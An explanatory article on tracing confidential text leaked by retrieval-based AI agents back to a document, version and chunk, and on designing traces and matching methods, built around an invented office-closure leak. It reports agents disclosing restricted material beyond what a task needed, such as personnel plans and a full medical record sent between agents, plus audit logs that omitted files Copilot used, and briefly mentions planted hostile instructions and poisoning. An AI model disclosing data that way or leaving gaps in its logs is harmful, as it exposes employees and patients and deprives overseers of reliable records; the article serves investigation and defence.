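# Tracing leaked content from AI agents to the retrieved source, and estimating whether it will leak again

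## What counts as a leak from an agent that retrieves documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers each question with the help of passages fetched from a document store. A model's knowledge stops when its training ends, so it has never seen a company's contracts or yesterday's minutes. Teaching it that material means changing its weights, the learned parameters, which many suppliers do not release. RAG instead adds the relevant text to the model's input when a question is asked, without changing the weights. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, call it the default way to adapt a model to knowledge missing from its parameters.

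Retrieval can give the model text that the person asking should never see. If the model repeats that text, someone has to work out which document it came from and whether the next person with a similar question will get it too.

### From a question to an answer

Before anyone submits a query, software splits each document into chunks, passages that are stored and retrieved as single units. The simplest method cuts after a fixed number of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), with some overlap between neighbouring chunks. It cuts regardless of meaning, so a chunk can hold half an argument, or a sensitive sentence without the heading that marks the document as confidential. A second model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The chunks and their embeddings make up the index.

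When a question arrives, the system embeds it the same way and compares it with every chunk. A common measure is the inner product, which multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. A larger total means a closer match. The search returns the k chunks with the highest scores, called the top-k. Many systems also run a keyword search and merge the two rankings, because keyword search works better for names and identifiers.

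Some of those chunks may still not reach the model. A reranker can reorder them, and a further step can trim or drop some. What remains, called the prompt-used chunks, goes into the prompt with the question. Anyone tracing a leak needs this list, because a chunk that the search found but the prompt never contained cannot have supplied the model's words on that call.

*RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) formally describes how a system answers a question using retrieved documents. A retriever R takes the query q and the document store D and returns the top-k set D_q. The system joins the query and this set into an augmented query, q′ = (q, D_q), and the generator G, a language model, produces the answer y = G(q′). The store can affect y only through D_q, which makes tracing feasible because an investigator has to check, say, ten chunks instead of a million documents.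 But G can also draw on its training, so a sentence in y need not come from D_q. The notation has no term for the person asking, and unless someone adds a check on who that is, the search ranks documents only by their similarity to the question.

### What an agent adds

An agent is a language model that takes several steps and calls tools, including document search. Tang and colleagues distinguish it from a plain RAG pipeline by who decides the order of steps. A pipeline's designer fixes the order beforehand, including any loops, while an agent chooses during the run whether to search, what to search for and when to stop.

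Microsoft's research system *AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026) gives a model four tools: search, find, open and summarize. One search call can include five rewordings of the question, each returning up to 10 results, so it can bring in 50 snippets before the system removes duplicates. The find tool looks for words inside one document. The open tool loads up to 1,800 lines at a time, so a match on one short passage can put most of a document in the prompt. The agents averaged about 4.5 to 4.8 tool calls each on a benchmark of hard retrieval questions. Companies have a good reason to want the full set of tools. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model, the score for putting the right document first rose from 8.4% with one search to 49.6% with all four tools.

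The system keeps the conversation in memory, so the answer to a follow-up question can draw on text retrieved for an earlier question. When the conversation nears its limit of 128,000 tokens, the model summarises its findings, and the software deletes any retrieved text the model has not marked for keeping. A sentence from a deleted chunk could therefore still reach an answer through the summary.

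*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody knows in advance which documents an agent will access. The only way to find out afterwards is from a retrieval trace, which records one run's query, the retrieved chunks with their identifiers and versions, the prompt and the output.

### Recipient and channel

The obvious definition of a leak is that the agent outputs secret text. Arzanipour and colleagues use a version of this definition, in which part of the store is marked as sensitive and verbatim leakage occurs if any piece of that part appears in the answer. In their example, a medical assistant is asked about common side effects of radiation therapy and includes identifiable details of a patient.

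That works for studying attacks, where the person asking is assumed to be an adversary, but it works badly in an office. A head of personnel who asks for a redundancy plan and gets it has received highly sensitive text, and nothing has gone wrong. Conversely, a remark about a colleague's holiday is hardly a secret, but it does not belong in a report to that colleague's manager.

Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, is a better starting point. It judges a flow of information by whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and the terms on which it is shared. The same sentence can be proper to send to one recipient and improper to send to another. The theory does not supply the rules, though. Thornton and colleagues give the example of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, which limits who may see a clinical record but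 does not necessarily settle which nurse in a clinic may open a given patient's file. A person with authority over the record has to decide that. If nobody has decided whom a document is for, there may be no correct answer to whether it leaked.

Whether a disclosure counts as a leak depends on the channel as well as the recipient. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) lists seven channels through which data can travel in a multi-agent system: the final output, messages between agents, tool inputs, tool outputs, shared memory, logs and saved files. Each has its own list of permitted content. In one audited healthcare workflow, a scheduling agent sent the user a clean appointment confirmation but sent another agent the patient's complete medical record. Across 4,979 runs, final outputs leaked in 27.2% of cases and messages between agents in 68.8%. The models date from 2024,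 and the standard is strict because it counts any field the task did not need, even if that field stays inside the system. A company with looser internal rules would count fewer leaks, but it would still have to look beyond the final output.

Channel Agent in Microsoft Teams answers questions inside a group chat, using the channel's files and messages. According to Microsoft, it checks the permissions of the person who asks but not those of everyone else in the channel, so it may post a summary of a document that the asker can open but some other readers cannot.

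A leak is the disclosure of information to a recipient, or through a channel, that the people responsible for the information did not intend.

### Oversharing, failed filters and hostile instructions

This kind of leak does not require an attacker. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 125 simulated office tasks. In a typical task, the agent retrieved four items that the recipient needed and four that the recipient should not get, such as personnel records or restructuring plans. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest leak rate, passing on at least one forbidden item in 15.8% of tasks, and Grok-3 had the highest, at 50.9%. DeepSeek-R1's low rate makes it look better than it was, because it also passed on only 53% of what the recipient did need. GPT-5 leaked more when the user stressed the importance of the task and asked it to be thorough, and its violation rate nearly doubled when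 the user also listed places to look.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found even higher rates in *AgentCIScope*, from 32.5% to 94.4% for 12 agents on 936 workspace tasks. Running each task five times raised the rates by 4 to 19 percentage points. CI-Work puts forbidden items within reach in every task, so its rates measure what models do with such material and don't estimate how often an everyday question leads to a leak.

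The most common route in workplaces is probably oversharing, where the user technically has access to a document that nobody meant them to see. John (2026), in the Fortune report *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* of 3 December, starts from a comic sketch in which Brenda, an invented employee, asks Microsoft's Copilot assistant for help with her first-quarter goals. Copilot consults a file named "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and advises her to plan around her job ending in February.

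Michael Bargury, technology chief of the security firm Zenity, told John that his firm had seen "many cases" of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had it. Zenity sells software for policing agents, so he has a commercial interest in reporting such cases. But Microsoft, which has a commercial interest in playing down the problem, also calls oversharing one of the most common risks in deploying Copilot.

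The mechanism is mundane. Copilot surfaces only data that the user has at least permission to view, as Microsoft explains, but that permission often reaches much further than it should. John blames company-wide sites, public links and old groups whose access nobody has checked for years. Effort used to hide the problem. Finding a stray salary file might have taken a curious employee untold hours, and an agent does not tire. An administrator could fairly reply that no rule was broken in such a case, because the permission existed. The definition above counts it as a leak all the same, since a stale group membership is poor evidence of what anyone intended. (Microsoft's guidance is to clean up the permissions; Bargury stresses monitoring the agents.)

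A failed filter is a different fault, in which the organisation has set the right label or policy but the software does not act on it. Microsoft 365 Copilot had this fault in January 2026. Companies can label an email confidential and set a data loss prevention policy, a rule that restricts what software may do with labelled content. Copilot should then not summarise the email, though it may link to it.

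ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports that on 21 January someone first noticed Copilot Chat summarising emails despite their confidentiality labels. Microsoft tracked the fault as CW1226324 and attributed it to a code issue. It affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders but not inboxes. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that sent mail presumably included whole threads, and so other people's messages. Knutsson's *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security* reports that Microsoft began to roll out a fix in early February and did not disclose how many organisations were affected.

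Microsoft replied that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see." It also conceded that the behaviour fell short of its design, which excludes protected content from Copilot. NHS England, whose IT support dashboard carried a notice about the fault, similarly said that any emails Copilot processed stayed with their authors and that no patient data got out (Shrivastava, 2026, *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users*).

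The reply looks right about the recipient, since people saw summaries of mail in their own folders. But Copilot was still the wrong channel, because the label and the policy existed to keep that mail out of it. By the definition above this was a leak, though a narrow one, and a test that checked only who read the answers would have missed it.

A hostile instruction can also lead the model to disclose what it has retrieved. An attacker types the instruction into the question or plants it in a document the agent will read.

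### An invented incident

The rest of the argument uses one made-up example. An employee asks the company's agent what to plan for next quarter, and the answer includes the sentence "The Leeds support office closes on 28 February, affecting 41 staff." The company has not announced the closure, and the information comes from a document that the personnel department wrote for a group that does not include this employee.

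That document is HR-214. It has been through several versions, and somebody copied the crucial sentence into the notes of a meeting.

| Source | What it contains | Place in the incident |
|---|---|---|
| HR-214, version 7, chunk 12 | Leeds closes on 28 February, 41 staff | The source of the leak; in the prompt |
| HR-214, version 6 | Leeds closes on 31 March, 38 staff | The earlier version |
| Meeting notes MN-88, chunk 3 | A copy of the version 7 sentence | Also in the prompt |

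The top-k is 10, so a search returns ten chunks, and in this run two chunks in the prompt contained the same sentence. The employee's question was innocent. The answer doesn't show whether a permission was too broad or a filter failed. The company's security team doesn't have the table above, so it starts with only the leaked sentence and whatever the system recorded.

They need to know which source the sentence came from, even though two chunks contain identical words and an older version of the document contains nearly the same ones. They also need to know whether that source caused the leak, since the model might have gotten the fact from somewhere else, such as an earlier conversation. Finally, they need to know whether the fact will leak again when the next employee asks about next quarter in different words.

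## Recording a trace that identifies document, version and chunk

The security team investigating the Leeds sentence can use only what the system recorded while it was answering. Asking the agent the same question a week later is a poor substitute, because by then somebody may have edited or moved HR-214 or rebuilt the index. The system has to record a trace during every run, since nobody knows at the time which answer will turn out to be a leak.

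The trace has to cover both the search and what the model did with the results. For *RAGTrace*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people who study language models or use them in specialist work. When an answer was wrong, the interviewees struggled to tell whether the search had missed the relevant text or the model had misread it. A leak raises a similar difficulty. A log of the search alone shows that HR-214 came up but not whether the model saw it, while a log of the conversation alone shows the leaked sentence but not where it came from.

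### What each field is for

*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes a logging method that is a good starting point. Its system, RAGCharacter, investigates poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in the document store to make the model give wrong answers. RAGCharacter writes a log during an ordinary RAG run, then searches for the responsible passage in a second pass. The log contains the ranked top-k list with identifiers, the subset of chunks that went into the prompt, each chunk's offsets (the character positions where it starts and ends in the prompt), the complete prompt and the output. Recording the log takes no extra model calls.

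The method carries over to leaks because the logging doesn't depend on what was wrong with the answer. However, Cui and Liu do not list the user among the things to log, since poisoned text does harm whoever reads it. To tell whether the employee was entitled to see HR-214, an investigator also needs the user's identity and group memberships. The trace should record the memberships as they stood at the time of the request, since an administrator may change them the next day. It should also record the rule that let each chunk through, so that an investigator can tell whether a permission was too broad or a filter failed.

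RAGCharacter's method of choosing runs to investigate doesn't suit leaks either. It selects a run when the answer overlaps with the text of a chunk in the prompt. In an office assistant, that would select almost every good answer, because the assistant is meant to repeat retrieved text. A leak investigation has to start from a complaint or from a check on who received what.

The trace needs to include both the words the employee typed and the query the agent sent to the search tool. The team needs the agent's query to explain why a harmless question about planning retrieved a personnel file, and the original wording to tell whether the employee was trying to get confidential information. An agent may send several rewordings at once, so the trace needs a separate list of results for each.

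That list should include ranks and scores. Without them, the team can see that the search found HR-214 but not whether it ranked first by a wide margin or barely made tenth place, and the two cases suggest different odds of its being retrieved again. The trace also has to mark which chunks went into the prompt. RAGCharacter's software assumes ten chunks when the log doesn't give the number. If the Leeds run put only six of its ten retrieved chunks in the prompt, the software would wrongly count the other four as possible sources of the leak.

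Repeating the original search requires a snapshot of the index, meaning its state on that day, and the name of the embedding model. A new embedding model produces different numbers for the same texts, and so a different ranking, even if no document has changed.

To reproduce the model's answer, the team needs the full prompt, including the standing instructions and any earlier conversation, as well as the model version and its settings. Suppliers often serve a date-stamped version of a model under a general name, so the trace should record the version that answered. The most important setting is the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words. The trace should also include the output, because without it the team has only the employee's screenshot or recollection of the sentence.

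The trace needs the prompt and output of every model call the agent makes, linked by a shared run number, because HR-214 might enter on the second call and reach the answer only through a summary.

### Why a link is not enough

A file's name or a link to it identifies the document but not the words the agent retrieved, because both lead to the file as it is today. If the personnel department has since issued version 8, or postponed the closure, the investigator may not find the sentence when they open HR-214.

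If the company keeps old versions, the investigator can use the time of the run to look up which one was current. But the index may lag behind the file, so for some hours after somebody saves version 7, a search may still return chunks of version 6, with its earlier figures. The trace therefore has to record the version that the index held during the run.

A link to the right version may still not lead to the text the agent retrieved. Petri (2024) reported that Microsoft's audit records for Copilot in meetings would include a link to the meeting's video file. Copilot answers questions about a meeting from the transcript, so an investigator following that link would have to find the passage in a recording that Copilot had not used.

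Chunk numbers can change too. Suppose the indexing software cuts HR-214 into chunks of 1,200 characters, with a 100-character overlap. Chunk 12 then covers characters 12,100 to 13,300. If an engineer later shortens the chunks to 800 characters to improve search results, chunk 12 covers characters 7,700 to 8,500. The Leeds sentence, which starts at character 12,512, is now in chunk 18, even though the text hasn't changed. A trace that records only "HR-214, chunk 12" leads to the wrong passage, so the trace also needs to record the chunk's start and end positions.

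A hash in the trace makes such changes detectable. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 64 characters for the common function SHA-256. The same text always produces the same string, and changing one character produces an unrelated one. If the trace holds the hash of chunk 12, an investigator can hash any candidate text and check whether it is the text the index held. Version 6 would not match because its date and staff number differ. A version 7 that somebody had overwritten without raising the version number would not match either.

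RAND's *Data Provenance*, a guide to tracking the sources of an AI system's data, lists document hashing as one way to check that a file is genuine and intact. It also notes that tracking usually starts at ingestion, when documents enter the system. That is the right time to compute a hash of each chunk. Computing a second hash when the chunk goes into the prompt takes little effort and shows whether some step in between has trimmed or rewritten the text.

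Two versions of a document may share the same text and therefore the same hash. If the opening paragraph of HR-214 is the same in versions 6 and 7, the trace also needs the version number to distinguish them. Hashes also don't show partial overlap. The meeting notes, MN-88, contain the same Leeds sentence as chunk 12 of HR-214, but because they include other remarks, the two chunks have completely different hashes. Finding the shared sentence requires comparing the texts themselves.

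### A sample record

The table gives the Leeds run's record for the chunk at the centre of the incident. All values are invented, and the hash is shortened.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Run | 7731, model call 2; 9 December, 10:42 |
| User | Employee E-3307; groups: All staff, Support |
| Access rule | Allowed: site open to All staff; no confidentiality label |
| Original query | What should I plan for next quarter? |
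| Rewritten query | next quarter office changes and deadlines |
| Rank and score | 2 of 10; 0.81 |
| In prompt | Yes, with 5 other chunks |
| Document | HR-214, version 7 |
| Chunk | 12; characters 12,100 to 13,300 of the document |
| Chunk hash | SHA-256, 4be1…9c07 |
| Index and embedding model | Snapshot of 8 December; embedding model 2 |
| Position in prompt | Characters 4,380 to 5,580 |
| Model and settings | Dated version of the answering model; temperature 0.2 |
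| Full prompt and output | References to a restricted store |

Unlike the leaked sentence, the record shows that the site holding HR-214 was open to all staff and that the document had no label for a filter to act on. The leak was therefore due to oversharing rather than a filter failure.

The investigator can use the offsets to convert positions between the prompt and the document by addition. The Leeds sentence is 67 characters long and starts 412 characters into the chunk, so it runs from character 4,792 to 4,859 in the prompt and from 12,512 to 12,579 in version 7 of HR-214. Cui and Liu also keep the positions within both the chunk and the prompt, so that anyone can check a finding against the logged text. The chunk from MN-88 and the other four in the prompt have records of the same form.

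### What current tools record

Most companies will use the traces their software already produces. The main attempt to standardise these is OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Each operation is recorded as a span, and the standard's conventions fix the names of the fields in each span. Version 1.40 of the conventions added a span for retrieval, according to Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026).

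OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are unfinished. The project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and that repository had no official release by 21 August (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*).

Microsoft's audit records for Copilot let administrators see who used Copilot, when, and which resources it accessed. Microsoft generates them automatically for its own Copilot applications if a company has auditing switched on. Neither the conventions nor the audit records cover all the fields in the Leeds table.

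| What the trace needs | Generative AI conventions | Copilot audit record |
|---|---|---|
| User | No field | Yes |
| Query text | Optional | Message number only |
| Search results | Document identifier and score, optional | Files accessed, without ranks or scores |
| Document version, hash, chunk boundaries | No fields | No fields |
| Full prompt | Optional | No |
| Version of the answering model | Yes | Yes |
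| Output text | Optional | Message number only |

"Optional" here means off until somebody turns it on. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* tells software makers not to capture instructions, inputs and outputs by default, because such text is often sensitive and large. The retrieved documents and the search text are also opt-in. A company that installs the standard tooling and never changes the settings will know which model answered the employee and how many tokens it used, but not that HR-214 was involved.

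Even with all logging switched on, the trace does not record the document's version. As of late November 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* specifies at least an identifier and a relevance score for each retrieved document, so a company can add its own fields, including one for the version. A cruder fix is to have the indexing software write "HR-214, version 7, characters 12,100 to 13,300" into the identifier, which is free text. Software makers may also let users shorten the logged prompt, which saves space but prevents a faithful replay.

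Microsoft lists more detail about each file. A Copilot record can hold the file's identifier, address and name, its sensitivity label's identifier, and whether Copilot read or changed it. The record also gives the agent's version. For the Leeds run it would identify the employee and HR-214, which may be enough when only one file could be the source. It would not show which version of the file the index held or which passage went into the prompt. A file in the record may also have contributed nothing to the answer.

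The conversation itself is stored elsewhere, in compliance records that Microsoft keeps in users' mailboxes. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) found that these records also list the files Copilot consulted, in an encoded form that is easy to decode. An investigator can combine the two kinds of record to get fairly close to a trace, though still without chunks.

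### Missing entries

An investigator who relies on a log assumes that it is complete. Cui and Liu make this assumption explicit by leaving infrastructure tampering out of scope. In August 2025 the assumption failed for Copilot without any tampering, because the audit record omitted files whose contents Copilot had used to answer certain requests.

Zack Korman, the technology chief of a software start-up, noticed the fault in early July 2025 and told Microsoft, according to heise online's *AI assistant*. Microsoft told him that the fix would roll out on 17 August, and that the company would neither notify customers nor issue the public identifier that security teams use to track flaws. Michael Bargury of Zenity had pointed to errors in the same logging at a security conference a year earlier. After the fix, Office 365 for IT Pros tried one request of an affected kind and found the files in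 the record. The fix can't restore the entries missing from the months before.

heise online's headline calls the logs "falsified". "Incomplete" is closer, because Copilot did write an entry, with the file left out of it. For anyone tracing a leak the effect is just as bad. An entry without HR-214 looks the same whether Copilot never opened the file or opened it and failed to record it. A file's presence in the log is therefore good evidence that the agent used it, while its absence is weak evidence that the agent did not, unless somebody has tested the logging for that kind of request.

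Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a simple test of logging in Microsoft's tool for building custom agents. The researchers made a new agent, changed its settings in ways that Microsoft's documentation lists as logged, waited 24 hours and looked for the entries. From at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, Copilot Studio did not log some administrative changes, including changes to who could use an agent. Microsoft repaired the logging by early October. In later tests, two of the four kinds of event again appeared only some of the time, and in March 2026 Microsoft replied that its engineers could not reproduce the problem. Datadog sells monitoring software and has an interest in finding such gaps, but Microsoft had confirmed the original fault.

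A company can test retrieval the same way, by planting a harmless document, asking the agent about it in a dozen ways and checking that every run's trace lists it. It should repeat the test after each update, since Datadog saw a repaired log fail again within weeks.

### The trace as a second copy of the secret

OpenTelemetry gives storage cost as one reason to leave content out of the logs. Suppose a company's agent handles 10,000 questions a day, with five model calls per question and a 30,000-token prompt per call. At about four characters per token, the prompts take up 6 gigabytes a day, or a little over a terabyte in 180 days. A record of each call's ten search results, at 200 bytes per result, takes about 18 gigabytes over the same period. But even a terabyte of storage is cheap for a company with that many questions.

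Many monitoring systems save space by keeping only a sample of runs. A sample is enough for measuring speed, but a leak in a run outside it leaves no record to investigate. Under OpenTelemetry's guidance, a company can attach its own routine for uploading content to separate storage, and that routine should cover every run, sampled or not.

It is harder to decide how long to keep the traces. By default, Microsoft keeps Copilot audit logs for 180 days, depending on the licence and settings. A company that had kept the default and read about the missing entries in August 2025 could look back only to February, although Bargury's warning came in summer 2024. Keeping logs longer helps investigators, but it also gives the other side in a lawsuit more records to request. According to the law firm Redgrave, cited in Office 365 for IT Pros, if a record shows that Copilot opened a file for someone,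 even briefly, a court request may cover that file too.

The most awkward drawback is that a complete trace of the Leeds run contains the Leeds sentence at least three times, twice in the prompt and once in the answer. Even if the personnel department restricts HR-214, every engineer with access to the traces can still read about the closure. If the company sends its traces to an outside monitoring service, that service will have the sentence too. Logs are one of the seven channels in the AgentLeak study, and here the company would have opened that channel to investigate a leak.

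The alternative is to store pointers and hashes in place of text. The trace holds, for example, "HR-214, version 7, characters 12,100 to 13,300" and a hash, and an investigator with the right permissions fetches the passage from the document store. The secret stays in one place, under one set of permissions, and can be deleted there. To replay the run, the investigator rebuilds the prompt from the pointers, the standing instructions and the conversation. A logged hash of the whole prompt shows whether the rebuilt version matches the original.

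This works only as long as the document store keeps old versions. A natural reaction to a leak is to delete the file, but if the personnel department deletes version 7, the pointer no longer leads to the text. The hash can then only confirm whether a copy from somewhere else matches. Storing only a hash of the answer would be worse, because nobody could search it for a word such as "Leeds".

A plain hash also does not hide its text completely. Suppose an employee can read the log and has an old copy of version 6, and only the closing date and the staff number in chunk 12 have changed. Combining every date in a year with every staff number up to 1,000 gives 365,000 candidate texts, and a laptop can hash them all in seconds. The candidate that matches the logged hash reveals the new closing date. A keyed hash, which mixes a secret key into the calculation, prevents this as long as the people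 who read the log do not have the key.

It is probably sensible to keep two kinds of record. Every run gets pointers and keyed hashes, which the company can keep for a year or more. Full prompts and outputs go into a separate encrypted store that few people can read, and are deleted after perhaps three months. When someone reports a leak, the security team immediately copies out the relevant run, before anyone cleans up the source. OpenTelemetry also recommends external storage, with references in the trace, for production systems that handle sensitive data, but in April 2026 its text still listed a shared format for those references as a to-do.

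Whoever builds the agent's index should exclude the trace store. Otherwise, when another employee asks about next quarter, the agent may retrieve the leaked answer from the trace.

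## Matching the leaked text to a document, a version and a chunk

Using the trace, the security team can limit its search to the six chunks that went into the prompt. It first has to decide exactly which claim to look for. It then searches the chunks for that claim and works out which versions and copies of a document could have supplied it.

### Isolating the claim

Comparing the whole answer with whole chunks works badly. Chunk 12 of HR-214 is 1,200 characters long, or roughly 200 words, and the leaked sentence has 11 words. Even a perfect copy of the sentence would cover only about 5% of the chunk, which looks like no match. A long answer can also appear to match almost any chunk, because it contains many common words such as "the" and "on".

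The team should therefore take the leaked sentence by itself and split it into separate facts: the Leeds support office is closing, the date is 28 February, and 41 staff are affected. The method in *Attributable by Construction* (2026), designed for multi-document summaries, similarly breaks each generated sentence into its smallest facts and tests each one against the cited passage. It does this because a check on the whole sentence can miss an extra clause that the passage does not support. In a leak, that clause may be the sensitive part.

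Some facts narrow the search more than others. Hundreds of a company's documents may mention Leeds, but very few will contain both "28 February" and "41". The search also has to allow for other ways of writing a fact, such as "28/02", "Feb 28" or "the last day of February" for the date.

### Exact text and shared words

Exact matching looks for runs of identical text. The source sentence in version 7 is "The Leeds support office will close on 28 February, affecting 41 staff", and the agent wrote "closes" instead of "will close". A search for the full leaked sentence therefore finds nothing, but a search for parts of it finds a run of six identical words, "on 28 February, affecting 41 staff".

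A six-word match is weaker evidence when the team has searched more text. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, present SimpleTrace, a tool that compares a model's output with its entire training corpus. The largest corpus they used has about 6 trillion tokens. They wrote prompts from test sentences that did not occur in the corpora, yet those sentences shared runs of 6.5 to 8 tokens with the corpora on average, and in one case 49. The six Leeds words would be weak evidence in a search of that size, but a run that includes both the date and the staff number is very unlikely to be a coincidence among six chunks.

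SimpleTrace finds every stretch of the output that occurs word for word in the corpus, keeps the stretches made up of the rarest words, and fetches up to ten documents containing each one. Barmina and colleagues tested it with 360 verbatim queries, four from each of 90 documents: the document itself (up to 1,000 tokens) and extracts from its start, middle and end. The tool returned the source document for 357 queries. The other three contained text that occurred in more than ten documents, and the tool returned other documents with the same text, which also counted as a pass. So exact matching reliably finds copied text, but it can't tell which copy is the original. Barmina and colleagues note that the tool does not detect paraphrases.

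Matching copied text can miss paraphrased leaks, which is a serious gap. In an experiment in *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a filter on short runs of copied text reduced the copying of 20-token passages to 0.0%, but an attacker who could ask three questions still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts.

A more forgiving measure is ROUGE-L, which uses the longest common subsequence, meaning the longest list of words that appear in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The recall form of the score divides the length of that list by the number of words in the source:

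recall = (words shared in order) / (words in the source sentence)

The leaked sentence shares ten words in order with version 7: "The Leeds support office", "on 28 February" and "affecting 41 staff". The source sentence has 12 words, so the recall is 10/12, or 0.83. In version 6 the date is 31 March and the number of staff is 38, so only seven words match and the recall is 7/12, or 0.58.

*LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on RAG systems, counts a chunk as leaked when its recall exceeds 0.5. It uses recall instead of the F1 score, which also penalises extra words in the answer, because extra text around a secret doesn't make it safer. Both versions of the Leeds sentence pass this threshold.

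Zhang and colleagues also tried thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9 and found that the choice generally made little difference. Company emails were an exception, with measured leakage for one attack falling from 24.8% to 12.0% as the threshold rose. The researchers' explanation for the general pattern is that a model either obeys the attacker and copies whole chunks or refuses and reveals nothing, so few scores fall in between. An innocent question to an office assistant, however, tends to produce intermediate scores, because the assistant rewrites a sentence or two from a chunk and leaves out the rest.

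The table shows the recall for the actual leak and for three other answers the agent might have given.

| Answer | Recall against version 7 | Recall against version 6 |
|---|---|---|
| The leaked sentence | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| "Leeds shuts at the end of February, which hits 41 people" | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| The same news in Polish, sharing only "Leeds", "28" and "41" | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| "The Leeds office closes next quarter, with about 40 staff leaving" | 0.33 | 0.33 |

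A ROUGE-L threshold of 0.5 accepts version 6, which has the wrong date and number, and rejects a faithful paraphrase of version 7. Template wording can also inflate the score. If another personnel file said "The York support office will close on 3 May, affecting 12 staff", it would score 0.50 against the leaked sentence without sharing the place, date or number. ROUGE-L is useful for ranking the six chunks, but someone still has to read the top-ranked ones.

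### Embeddings and model judges

When the answer is a paraphrase or a translation, the team can compare embeddings instead of words. *LMLineage* (Hou, Geng et al., 2026) tested this on 71 Chinese answer sentences that a model had written from web pages. On nearly all of them, word-based scores fell far below the usual thresholds for plagiarism or duplicate text. Embeddings did better, provided that the comparison used the best-matching stretch of each document. Using that stretch beat using the whole document on 84.5% of the sentences, because menus and other clutter on the page diluted the whole-document score.

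They also found that comparing an answer with more candidates can make the result worse. One of their methods compared each answer sentence with every sentence of the input. A web page had thousands of sentences and the user's question had two or three, so the page often had the closest match by chance. This method identified the right kind of source about 50% of the time, against 73% for a method that used only the best-matching passage from each document. The same bias would favour long documents in a leak investigation, which is a good reason to search the chunks used in the prompt first, rather than the whole index.

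Embedding scores are hard to interpret as absolute numbers. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) tested six embedding models on the same sentence pairs using cosine similarity, which reaches 1 when two texts' embeddings point in the same direction. A cut-off of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the pairs with one model and 84.5% with another. Fitting a curve to pairs that people had rated made scores comparable across models, but this correction preserves the order of each model's scores, so a wrong version ranked above the right one will stay there.

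Embedding similarity can easily match leaked text to the wrong document, because embeddings are poor at capturing the details that matter most here. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence about funding that "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original, and negating the sentence gave 0.98. A memo saying that the Leeds office will not close could therefore look like an excellent match for a leak saying that it will.

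Embedding models also represent numbers poorly. In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, Opitz and Michail (2026) tested 24 models on lengths, weights, volumes and times. Two popular models placed 2.5 metres closer to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres, apparently because the strings look alike. Overall, the models ranked distances between quantities correctly 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When Hou and colleagues replaced 75% of the tokens at random, embedding similarity fell only from 1.00 to 0.95, which they present as a strength. But a score that changes so little will not reveal a change from 41 staff to 38.

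The remaining option is to have a language model judge whether a chunk supports the claim. A judge can handle paraphrase and translation, and it can compare dates between the two texts. *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi et al., 2025) tested automatic judges of citations in answers written from retrieved text. The best method had a correlation of 0.73 with human ratings (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.42 for an older method that checked only whether the cited passage implied the statement. The tests used GPT-4o, and current models would probably do better. Rating a citation is also a vaguer task than the security team's.

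The team can make the judge's task easier by asking about one fact and one chunk at a time, for example whether chunk 12 gives 28 February as the closing date. The team can also require the judge to quote the words it relies on, so that an exact search can confirm they are in the chunk. The judge will see the secret, so it should be a model that the company already trusts with personnel files.

Summaries are the hardest case, because the claim may not be in any one chunk. *GenProve* (2026) distinguishes between quotation, compression, which condenses information from several places, and inference, which states a conclusion that the sources support. Suppose the agent had written "About 60 jobs will go in the north", adding the 41 in Leeds to 19 in another file. Neither file contains the number 60. A judge that checked each chunk separately might reject both, so the team would have to show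 it several chunks together and record every one the claim depends on.

### Telling versions and copies apart

Similarity scores do not reliably separate versions of a document. *VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) compared two systems on 100 questions about 34 software documents that exist in many versions. An ordinary RAG system answered 58% correctly, and a system that kept a record of versions and the changes between them answered 90%. On questions about the contents of a particular version, the ordinary system answered 55% correctly and the version-aware system 100%. The ordinary system kept retrieving near-identical text from the wrong version.

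For the Leeds leak, the team should likewise start with the version field in the trace. The six chunks in the trace include one from version 7 and none from version 6, which rules out version 6.

If the trace has no version field, or includes chunks from both versions, the team should list the differences between the versions and check the leaked sentence against only those. Here the sentence matches version 7 on both the date and the number of staff, so version 7 is the source, however close the two versions' overall scores are.

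Identifying the version depends on the agent having repeated the details accurately. One version gives 28 February and 41 staff, and the other gives 31 March and 38 staff. "Next quarter, with about 40 staff leaving" fits both, since the dates fall in the same quarter and both numbers round to 40, so either version could be the source. An answer that gave 28 February and 38 staff would match neither. The model might have blended two chunks or got a number wrong, and the list of chunks in the prompt would help to tell which.

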